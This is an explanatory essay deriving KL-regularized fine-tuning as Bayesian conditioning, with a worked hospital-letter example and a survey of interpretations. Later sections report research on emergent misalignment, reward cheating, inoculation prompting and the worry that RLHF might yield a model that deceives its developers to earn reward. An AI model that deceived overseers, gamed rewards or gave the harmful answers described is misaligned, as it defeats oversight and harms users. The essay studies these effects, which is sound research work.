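# KL-regularized fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning: what the tuned probabilities are about

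## How a KL penalty turns reward training into Bayes' rule

KL-regularized fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. The developer chooses a reward, which is a number attached to each text the model might produce, and trains the model to produce texts that score higher. The training objective also penalizes departures from the model's earlier behaviour by a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The exact optimal solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood.

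Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs given evidence, so it is natural to read the tuned model's probabilities as revised beliefs. It is harder than it looks to say what those beliefs would be about, and the answer depends on the details of the derivation.

### What the base model's probabilities are about

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole text x, written π(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next token from the probabilities it outputs.

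Suppose a hospital letter opens "The biopsy came back ..." and only two continuations are possible. The base model π₀, the model before any reward training, gives "benign" a probability of 0.30 and "malignant" 0.70.

Pretraining produces these numbers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes pretraining as adjusting the network's parameters to lower the negative log likelihood of a large collection of text. The penalty for each token, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

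The logarithm matters. Imagine a forecaster who believes that seven in ten such letters continue with "malignant" and who must announce a probability q. Her expected penalty is

−0.7·log q − 0.3·log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. Her expected penalty is 0.611 if she announces 0.7 (using natural logarithms, as everywhere below), 0.765 if she announces 0.9, and 0.693 if she announces 0.5. If she were instead paid the probability she put on whatever happened, her expected payment would be 0.3 + 0.4q. This grows with q, so she would do best to announce 1.

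A penalty is strictly proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected value only by reporting her true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Good (1952) with the result that log loss is strictly proper. Under a strictly proper penalty, the forecaster "is encouraged to quote her true belief" (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The linear payment, which comes up again when we introduce reward, is not strictly proper.

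A network starts with no belief to disclose, so in pretraining the distribution that the text came from takes the place of the forecaster's belief. To state the result one needs the KL divergence itself:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of the text's probability under p divided by its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any text has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. The order of p and q matters because the average is over texts drawn from p.

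Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes out the standard decomposition. If q is the distribution of the text, then

expected log loss = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

where H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is in itself. No change to the model alters H(q), so training can lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence, and the divergence reaches zero only at π = q. The same holds context by context. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem by which a strictly proper penalty, averaged over contexts, has its minimum exactly at the true conditional distribution for (almost) every context. For a language model the context is the text so far.

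This holds at the minimum, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, and actual models only approximate it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that log loss promotes calibration, meaning agreement between assigned probabilities and observed frequencies, provided that the training data represent the task well. With those caveats, the base model's 0.70 can fairly clearly be read as an estimate of how often documents in the training collection that begin this way continue with "malignant". Those documents are letters, so the 0.70 is about biopsies only to the extent that the letters report them correctly.

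### What reward training adds

In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) states that a language model is a policy and that generating a response means sampling from it. The model is still a distribution over texts, and only the training signal is new.

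The reward r(x) can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict which of two texts a person prefers, and its output is the reward. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can supply the reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fan points out that the objective has the same form in both cases and that only the source of r differs.

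If the developer maximizes only expected reward, the optimum is at an extreme, because expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, like the forecaster's payment under the bad rule. The best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or divides it among texts that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search missed nothing. In practice, collapsed models lose fluency and variety, and they cite reports of this from translation, summarization, story generation and code. In the biopsy letter, if the reward favored "benign" even slightly, its probability would go to 1.

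The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for drifting from the base model:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

The expectation is over texts drawn from π, the model being trained. The positive number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift from the base model, so a small β lets the reward dominate. When there is a prompt, everything in the formula is conditional on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the base model π₀ has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. That stage also uses log loss, so the account of the base model's probabilities still applies, but the text they describe now includes the example answers. The same work gives a second purpose for the penalty, which is to keep the tuned model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

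*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent methods for automatically checked rewards omit the KL penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty helps both reasoning performance and stability. The paper adds that without the penalty, any optimum is degenerate. The Bayesian result below therefore applies directly only to training with a KL penalty.

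### Where the maximum lies

Write the expectation and the divergence as sums over texts:

J(π) = Σ π(x)·r(x) − β·Σ π(x)·log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

Take −β outside both sums:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(x)·{ log[π(x)/π₀(x)] − r(x)/β }

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the two terms in the braces merge into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(x)·log{ π(x) / [π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)] }

This is nearly a KL divergence. The one defect is that the denominator, summed over all texts, need not come to 1. So call that sum Z and divide by it:

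Z = Σ π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the denominator inside the logarithm equals Z·π*(x). The factor Z contributes a constant, because the probabilities π(x) add up to 1, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So the maximum of J is β·log Z, and only π* attains it. The penalty measures divergence from the base model π₀, while the second term of the rewritten objective measures divergence from π*.

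The result requires only that β is positive and Z is finite, and Z is finite whenever the rewards have an upper bound. If the base model gives a text zero probability, so does the tuned model, whatever the reward. This restriction rarely matters in principle for language models, because they give nearly every sequence some probability, though it may be extremely small.

Fan derives the same π* another way, by setting derivatives to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and shows that it is unique because the objective is strictly concave. The form of the optimum depends on the objective, not on the training method. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) makes this point about the three best-known algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO. π* is therefore the target of these methods, but it can't be computed by listing all responses, and whether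 training gets close to it is an empirical question.

### The odds form

Z is a sum over every possible text, which makes π* awkward to use directly. Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

Tuning multiplies the base odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

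Two texts with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the base model, which serves as the prior. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change the optimum. Matrenok and colleagues observe that the optimum depends on the rewards and β only through their ratio, so doubling both has no effect either. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning without a value for β.

This form is fairly robust to changes in the training goal. Some developers train for success in at least one of k attempts, instead of in a single attempt. For rewards of 1 and 0, Matrenok and colleagues prove that the optimum is still the base model reweighted by an exponential of the reward, but with a β that varies from prompt to prompt. The ordinary objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every prompt. The k-attempt objective replaces the 1 in the exponent with k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the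 tuned model's chance of success in one attempt. For k = 4, that factor is 2.9 on a hard prompt with p* = 0.1 and 0.004 on an easy one with p* = 0.9, so the optimum on the easy prompt is almost the same as the base model.

### The optimality event

Nothing so far mentions evidence. To make π* a posterior one needs an event to condition on, and the literature supplies one by definition. Let O be a yes-or-no variable, the optimality variable, with

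p(O=1|x) = c·exp(r(x)/β)

where c is a constant small enough to keep the right-hand side from exceeding 1. Take the base model as the prior over texts and apply Bayes' rule:

p(x|O=1) = π₀(x)·c·exp(r(x)/β) / Σ π₀(x′)·c·exp(r(x′)/β)

The constant c cancels and the sum left in the denominator is Z, so the result is π*(x). The best policy under the penalized objective is therefore the base model conditioned on O.

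Filtering can do the same conditioning without any training. If we draw texts from the base model, keep each text x with probability p(O=1|x), and discard the rest, the texts we keep have exactly the distribution π*. Korbak and colleagues treat this filtering as the simplest method related to KL-regularized training, a different way of sampling from a posterior.

The definition of O is chosen to produce the desired answer. It exponentiates whatever reward the training uses and treats the result as a probability. Levine (2018) gives this definition, apart from the scaling, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, and grants that it might at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". To keep the probability from exceeding 1, he subtracts the maximum reward, so that all rewards are zero or negative. He also shows that every result stays the same if one deletes O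 from the model and keeps exp(r) only as a weighting factor. Fan accordingly describes the formula in guarded terms, as a "generalized Bayes update" with a "pseudo-likelihood". Interpretations of O also vary. For Levine, O=1 means that an agent's step is optimal. Korbak and colleagues introduce it as the statement that a language model is optimal, but in their worked case, a sentence later, it means that a text is inoffensive. The algebra is correct, but that doesn't settle whether O corresponds to anything in the world.

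### Why maximizing the objective is variational inference

Exact posteriors are often impossible to compute. Variational inference is the standard workaround: choose a family of distributions one can handle, and search it for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The search needs a quantity one can evaluate without knowing the posterior, and the usual choice is a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence. Here the evidence is O=1, and the bound, for any distribution π, is

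log p(O=1) ≥ E[log p(O=1|x)] − KL(π‖π₀)

Substituting the definition of O turns the right-hand side into J(π)/β + log c, so raising J raises the bound. By the identity derived above, the gap between the two sides is exactly KL(π‖π*). Reward training with a KL penalty is therefore variational inference, where the variational family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

Korbak and colleagues think this redescription is better because reward maximization degenerates without the divergence term, while minimizing a divergence from a target distribution works well without reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence explains why the tuning works. Whether or not that argument holds, their framing is useful in practice because it separates two failures that have different remedies. Someone can choose the wrong target distribution, or choose the right one and approximate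 it badly.

Supervised training can approximate the same target. Fan shows that training on the base model's own samples, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), minimizes KL(π*‖π), whereas KL-penalized reward training minimizes KL(π‖π*). If the network can represent π* exactly, both procedures have the same optimum. If it cannot, they may produce different approximations.

### Where the idea comes from

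The construction is older than language models. Levine traces it through Todorov's work on Kalman duality (2008), Toussaint's on stochastic optimal control (2009), Ziebart's on maximum entropy reinforcement learning (2010), and that of Kappen and colleagues on KL-divergence control (2012), all of which treat choosing actions as inference. Levine's tutorial assumes a uniform prior over actions, so its objective has an entropy bonus where language-model training has a KL penalty. The two agree because the divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. Replacing the uniform prior with an explicit prior policy gives the KL penalty, and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) does this in Levine's notation. Jaques and colleagues brought the penalty to sequence models in 2017 as "conservative fine-tuning" and in 2019 as KL-control,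 and Ziegler and colleagues made it part of the RLHF recipe in 2019. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that this recipe was already Bayesian inference. Physicists use the same mathematics under the name "free energy", and Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues survey the similarities in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026).

### The biopsy letter after tuning

In the hospital letter example, the base probabilities are 0.30 for "benign" and 0.70 for "malignant". Suppose raters now read the finished letters and approve the benign one with probability 0.8 and the malignant one with probability 0.2. The reward is the logarithm of the approval probability, r(x) = log p(approval|x), and β = 1.

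With this choice exp(r(x)/β) is the approval probability itself, so c can be 1 and O is simply the event that a rater approves. Korbak and colleagues use the same device in their example, where r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives

π*("benign") = (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. The base odds of "benign" are 3 to 7 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. Filtering letters by rater approval also gives 0.63. Of 1,000 letters from the base model, 300 contain "benign" and 700 contain "malignant". Raters approve about 240 of the first group and 140 of the second, so about 240 of the 380 approved letters contain "benign".

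The penalized objective J is maximized at the same number. The following table lists J for five candidate models. In every row, J equals log Z = log 0.38 = −0.968 minus the last column, up to rounding.

| Probability of "benign" | Expected reward | KL from base model | Objective J | KL to posterior π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no change) | −1.194 | 0 | −1.194 | 0.226 |
| 0.50 | −0.916 | 0.087 | −1.003 | 0.036 |
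| 0.63 | −0.734 | 0.234 | −0.968 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.500 | 0.534 | −1.035 | 0.067 |
| 1.00 | −0.223 | 1.204 | −1.427 | 0.460 |

The collapsed model in the bottom row, which always writes "benign", has the highest expected reward. With the KL penalty included, it scores lowest of the five, below even the untrained model.

The figure of 0.63 depends on the developer's settings as well as on the raters. With the same raters and β = 0.5, the odds of "benign" grow by a factor of 16 and its probability rises to 0.87. With β = 2, the probability rises only to 0.46. If the reward were the approval probability itself rather than its logarithm, β = 1 would give 0.44. The tuned model matches the base model conditioned on one rater's approval only when the reward is log approval and β = 1, or an equivalent setting. Adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor,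 gives an equivalent setting. The example uses log approval and β = 1 to give the Bayesian reading its best chance.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the raters' reasons for approving. Before tuning, the model gave "benign" a probability of 0.30, an estimate of how often letters that begin this way continue with that word. After tuning, it gives 0.63 for the same opening, though no pathologist has examined any tissue in between. This raises the question of what 0.63 is a probability of.

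## First view: the tuned model predicts text, given that the text is good

On one reading, called conditional prediction, 0.63 is still a prediction about text. It estimates what fraction of rater-approved letters with this opening continue with "benign". Tuning changes what the number estimates but adds no information about the tissue, so the number can change without any new examination.

### The argument against the decision-rule picture

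Korbak and colleagues make the theoretical case for this view. They object to treating a language model as a policy, because a policy is meant to pick the best action, while a generative model is meant to reproduce a range of outcomes at the right frequencies. Because a model that writes a complete text has no changing situation to respond to, maximizing reward amounts to searching for a single best text, which is why reward alone leads to collapse.

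A defender of reinforcement learning can fold the penalty into the reward. Define

r′(x) = r(x) + β·[log π₀(x) − log π(x)]

and the penalized objective becomes the plain expected value of r′. But r′ contains π, the model in training, so a text's reward falls as the model becomes more likely to write it. Korbak and colleagues accept the rewriting as correct. Their complaint is that nothing in reinforcement learning motivates this particular reward, whereas in the Bayesian derivation r′ is exactly what turns the objective into a divergence from the posterior π*.

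Korbak and colleagues' main argument is a double dissociation. To find out whether reward maximization or divergence minimization explains why KL-regularized tuning works, they look for cases of each without the other. Maximizing reward alone leads to collapse. They cite Generative Distributional Control, a fine-tuning method that Khalifa and colleagues published in 2021, as a case of minimizing divergence without maximizing reward. It obtains results comparable to KL-regularized tuning, but minimizes KL(π*‖π) instead of KL(π‖π*), and Korbak and colleagues note that this objective is no longer equivalent to reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised training also minimizes divergence without maximizing reward.

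The double dissociation is good evidence that the divergence keeps text fluent and varied, but weaker evidence about what the probabilities mean. Both halves of the argument rest on the standard that a method works when it preserves the distribution, which already favors generative models. Korbak and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They concede that a user may want only the single best output in translation or summarization, but reply that the full distribution is still useful there because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. They add that the single most probable output is often poor, so some methods do better by drawing on the whole distribution.

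They also list a regularity that their account does not yet explain. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The Bayesian posteriors follow the same pattern if rewards under the base model are normally distributed with variance σ². The posterior for a given β then has an expected reward σ²/β above the base model's and a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ·√2 times the square root of the divergence, whatever β is. But a network partway through training need not match any of these posteriors, so the calculation shows only that the Bayesian account is compatible with the finding.

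Korbak and colleagues separate the target distribution from the method of approximating it, which is the most useful part of their paper for the conditional-prediction reading. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Following Khalifa and colleagues, they build the target by giving every text with a curse word probability zero and rescaling the rest. That target is the base model conditioned on the event "this text contains no curse word". Anyone can check whether a text meets this condition, and the target does not depend on β. In this case there is little doubt about what the target's probabilities are about, even if a particular network approximates them badly.

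### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Korbak and colleagues' argument concerns how to describe the objective. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) address the further question of what sort of system the training produces.

They start by treating the base model as a predictor of the world as seen through a "camera", which is the whole process that turns events into training data, from people writing and websites publishing to developers collecting and filtering. A prompt conditions the predictor on the observation that this text exists. The predictor infers which states of the world would probably produce the text, then uses them to predict what comes next. In their example, the observation is that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family, but a model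 with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake instead.

One can condition the model only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, and not on the underlying fact that the diamond is there. The resulting samples reflect the model's predictions about the world, which may be wrong.

A prompt can express only the direct condition that the text starts with certain exact words, while a reward can express an indirect one, such as that the text meets certain criteria. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which is that RLHF produces "a predictive model that is implementing a particular conditional of a pre-trained distribution". They call this "plausible, but uncertain", and worry that RLHF might instead produce an agent that optimizes for high reward, possibly by deceiving its developers.

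They want the hypothesis to be true because it would give developers a means of control. With a predictor, a developer can look for a safe condition, such as a trustworthy human author, and choose the reward to select it. They see no reason to believe that changing the condition would stop an agent from pursuing its objective. They also expect a predictor to be easier to obtain. Given a good model of the world, the goal of predicting the next token takes little extra information to specify, whereas the goal of satisfying human preferences takes a great deal. They argue that if the hypothesis is false, every approach that relies on RLHF has a problem, because there is then no reason to expect that the result won't be deceptive.

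They describe two ways this view could fail. First, a base model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals. Reward training calls for one helpful character instead of the full range of human text, so it might lead the model to use that machinery to produce its own outputs and discard the rest. Second, a prompt supplies its condition from outside, but a tuned network has to encode it, and a complicated condition might take more room than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward.

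A KL penalty should help with the first problem, since it pushes the tuned model to stay capable of general prediction. A companion post, *Interactions with other approaches* (2023), goes further and says that the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. That doesn't follow, because the result concerns the distribution of outputs, and an agent that deliberately writes "benign" 63 percent of the time matches π* as well as a predictor does. The two could behave differently on other prompts, where the result gives no guarantee.

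A reader commenting on *Interactions with other approaches* worries that developers use much weaker penalties than Bayesian updating requires, which might resemble updating on a dataset with 50 copies of every example. In the biopsy letter example, with log approval as the reward, β = 1/50 amounts to conditioning on approval by 50 independent raters. This multiplies the odds of "benign" by 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. The result is still a conditional prediction, but only about four in a million of the base model's letters would meet the condition.

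### What the credence would be in

On this view, a tuned probability is a credence that a particular text occurs, given that a text of this kind was approved. In the hospital letter example, it is a credence of 0.63 that the letter continues with "benign", given that a rater approves the finished letter.

Because the credence is conditional, it doesn't require believing that approval has happened or will happen. It also differs from the probability that a rater would approve a letter with "benign" in it, which is 0.8 in the example. One could check the credence by collecting letters with this opening, keeping the approved ones and counting how many continue with "benign". A tuned model can therefore be well or badly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The main attraction of this view is that the tuned model's probabilities remain the same kind of thing as the base model's.

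The difficulty is in the phrase "of this kind", which is clear enough for a single prompt and a single rater. But a deployed model answers many prompts that no rater saw, and for those we need to know which condition the training selected.

### Which condition does training select?

If a developer rewards helpfulness, *Interactions with other approaches* lists several conditions that would each lead to high reward: the author is a very helpful AI, the author is an AI pretending to be helpful, or the following text is helpful. A reward for images that people find beautiful is ambiguous in the same way. The model might condition on a world more beautiful than the training data suggest, on the tastes of this particular rater, or on a sycophantic human who wants the rater's approval. Some rewards are less ambiguous, such as a reward of 1 for a cat in the picture and 0 otherwise, which corresponds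 to the condition that there is a cat in the picture. The researchers also suggest log-probability rewards like the one in the biopsy example, which would at least make the intended condition explicit.

The formula for π* cannot settle the matter, because it fixes response probabilities separately for each training prompt. A prompt outside the training set contributes nothing to the objective, so every answer to it is equally optimal.

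Suppose the letter's writer is hidden, and the base model gives equal probability to a plain writer and a soothing one. The plain writer continues the biopsy letter with "benign" with probability 0.10 and the soothing writer with probability 0.50, which average to the example's 0.30. The same raters approve the plain writer's letter with probability 0.26 and the soothing writer's with probability 0.50. Approval therefore raises the probability that the writer is the soothing one from 0.50 to 0.66.

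Now take an opening that never came up in training: "Your chances of a full recovery are ...". The plain writer continues with "good" 20 percent of the time and the soothing writer 90 percent, so the base model gives "good" 0.55. After training on the biopsy letter alone, its probability depends on what one takes the condition to be:

| Condition | "benign" in the biopsy letter | "good" in the recovery letter |
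|---|---|---|
| A rater approved the biopsy letter, and each letter has its own writer | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| A rater approved the biopsy letter, and one writer wrote both | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| A rater approved both letters, and each letter has its own writer | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The last row assumes that raters approve "good" and "poor" at the same rates as "benign" and "malignant". All three models maximize the training objective. The only difference between them concerns a letter that does not appear in the objective.

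A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt usually shifts its answers to other prompts. The direction of the shift is evidence about which condition, if any, the network is conditioning on.

### Experiments on prompts outside the training set

Betley and colleagues described the best-known shift of this kind in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

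Harmless training data can also lead to misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explain these results by a hidden author. They propose that a base model can simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Formally, they treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Hypotheses that predict the response gain weight, the others lose weight, and the result is a posterior distribution over possible Assistants. Someone who slips security holes into code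 is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable in every context. They apply the same reasoning to another result of Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

In terms of the two letters, this is the middle row of the table. It assumes that one author wrote all the responses, which prompt-by-prompt conditioning does not establish. The dialogue format makes this assumption reasonable, since every response appears under the same assistant's name.

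If fine-tuning works like conditioning, the tuned model should depend on the base model, because a posterior depends on its prior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some sign of this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The misalignment in their models was broad but uneven across questions, and the network's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues (2025, cited by Marks and colleagues) found an internal feature in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Both findings suggest that the fine-tuning used something already in the model, but they don't show that the size of the change follows Bayes' rule.

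Inoculation prompting comes closer to a test because it changes what the training data are evidence for without changing the responses. Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Without the instruction at test time, the new model almost never answered in Spanish, but it often still used capitals. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced about 60 percent Spanish and 40 percent French. When the instruction preceded only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

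The same method works on emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", sharply reduced the misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks to earn reward, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior. For the insecure code, a placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of the fault did not help.

Conditioning on an author predicts this pattern. Suppose the biopsy letter had opened with an order to reassure the patient, and both kinds of writer obeyed equally often. Approval would then be equally likely for either writer, so it would not be evidence for either. The probability of the soothing writer would stay at 0.50, and the probability of "good" in the recovery letter would stay at 0.55.

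Tan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on training pressure. The instruction makes the response less surprising, so the network needs less general change to fit it. This also fits the results, without hypotheses about authors. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that is consistent with both explanations. Wichers and colleagues split 3,372 instructions into a training half and a test half, and trained a model toward replies that were playful but also brief, which was undesirable. Asking for brevity during training preserved almost all the playfulness and removed almost all the brevity at test time. In some cases the instruction drew out more of a trait than the training favored, and the trait then declined. A Bayesian would expect this, because a reply less brief than the instruction calls for is evidence against a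 brief author.

Other results fit conditioning less well. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, then used each name as an inoculation. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also reduced the use of capitals, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Models inoculated against broad misalignment could still show it when given a short test-time instruction about code security.

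A larger limitation is that Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, so their experiments bear on the general idea that fine-tuning acts like conditioning, but not on the formula for π*. They do cite Azarbal and colleagues, who found a related method effective in reinforcement learning.

Marks and colleagues discuss that general idea as the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their tests, the text is written as a message from a user who will flip a coin and ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it lands heads, or with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text ends just as the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it favored the outcome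 that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

If training had taught the model only about the Assistant's character, the coin should have stayed even, because the Assistant does not flip it. So the result counts against a condition on the author alone, but not against one on the whole text. If the condition is that raters approve the complete exchange, an exchange that begins with a request for mass poisoning is less likely to qualify, and the coin should lean toward heads. Marks and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that the model may have learned to predict contexts in which events go the way the Assistant prefers. Another explanation they consider is that the network has preferences of its own, in which case it would not be purely predicting text. The coin flips are consistent with both explanations.

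### A model of text or a decision-maker?

Korbak also posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, where commenters discussed the premise that collapse is a fault. One commenter accepted the distinction between choosing a target and approximating it, but thought developers should often want a model with no randomness left, because the best action is not random and a model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. If a user wants ten different attempts at a problem, the commenter argued, the reward can include variety directly, for instance by asking for a solution on the assumption that the earlier attempts failed. The commenter saw staying close to web text as a stopgap, useful for keeping the model exploring and for stopping it from changing faster than the reward model could keep up, and credited Jacob Hilton with the observation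 that many methods currently do this well enough. If Hilton is right, the success of the KL penalty is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation in particular.

The reply was that someone who wants a good predictor of the world has a principled reason to stay close to the data, because the penalty is what lets us interpret the feedback as extracting a conditional distribution. The reply also raised doubts that people will ever give reliable feedback on whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing text protects against a model that exploits errors in the feedback.

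Another commenter raised the case of a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person, where each output affects what the model sees next. Korbak granted that one can treat such a model as a separate distribution for each situation, that each distribution would probably collapse onto a single best action, and that reinforcement learning should arguably produce this result. He attributed the remaining disagreement to whether one wants a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. He suggested that closeness to the knowledge and rules of inference in human language might have value in itself for a conversational store of knowledge, but might be only a means to an end for a decision-maker.

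That answer helps a developer choose an objective, but it doesn't show what a given network has become, because a developer who wants a model of text can still end up with a decision-maker.

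## Second view: tuned probabilities are choices, not credences

A good rock-paper-scissors player plays rock about a third of the time. That third is the rate at which she makes a choice, not her degree of belief in anything. On the policy reading, the tuned model's 0.63 is likewise the rate at which the model writes "benign" after this opening. The network may contain beliefs of some kind, but on this reading the output probabilities are not those beliefs.

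### Bayes' rule as a redescription

The derivation of the optimum π* did not use the optimality event O, and Levine's results also hold without it. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) accept that some reinforcement learning algorithms are equivalent to an inference problem under certain conditions, but say that the probabilities in that problem are then "dummy variables", which do not represent the probability that an action is optimal.

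A weighted die shows how little the Bayesian form requires. Suppose someone weights a fair die so that six comes up half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. Define an event O that has probability 1 given a six and 0.2 given any other face. Conditioning the fair die on O gives a six with probability

(1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6 × 0.2) = 1/2

and each other face a tenth. The weighted die is therefore the "posterior" of the fair one, though nobody would say that it has learned anything. The same construction works for almost any change to any distribution, as long as the ratio of new to old probabilities has an upper limit. So the fact that we can write tuning as conditioning is weak evidence that the result is a belief.

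The redescription isn't evidence against belief either. In the biopsy letter, with log approval as the reward and β = 1, O is the event that a rater approves the letter, which can happen whether or not anyone applies Bayes' rule. The redescription argument is therefore weaker here than in cases where O has no meaning apart from the formula.

### Where the randomness comes from

Suppose the network's credence that the biopsy was malignant is 0.7, and the reward is now 1 for a letter with the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. "Malignant" then gets an average reward of 0.7 and "benign" gets 0.3. Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes "malignant" every time, so the output doesn't show that the network is still uncertain about the tissue.

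With the penalty, some randomness returns. If the base model writes "malignant" 70 percent of the time, tuning multiplies those odds by exp(0.4/β):

| β | Probability of writing "malignant" | Credence that it was malignant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| no penalty | 1 | 0.70 |

The reverse case is also a problem for the credence reading. Suppose every patient in the tuning data whose letter opens this way has a malignant growth, so the reward is exactly 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign". With β = 1, the best policy still writes "benign" 14 percent of the time, even though no uncertainty about the diagnosis remains.

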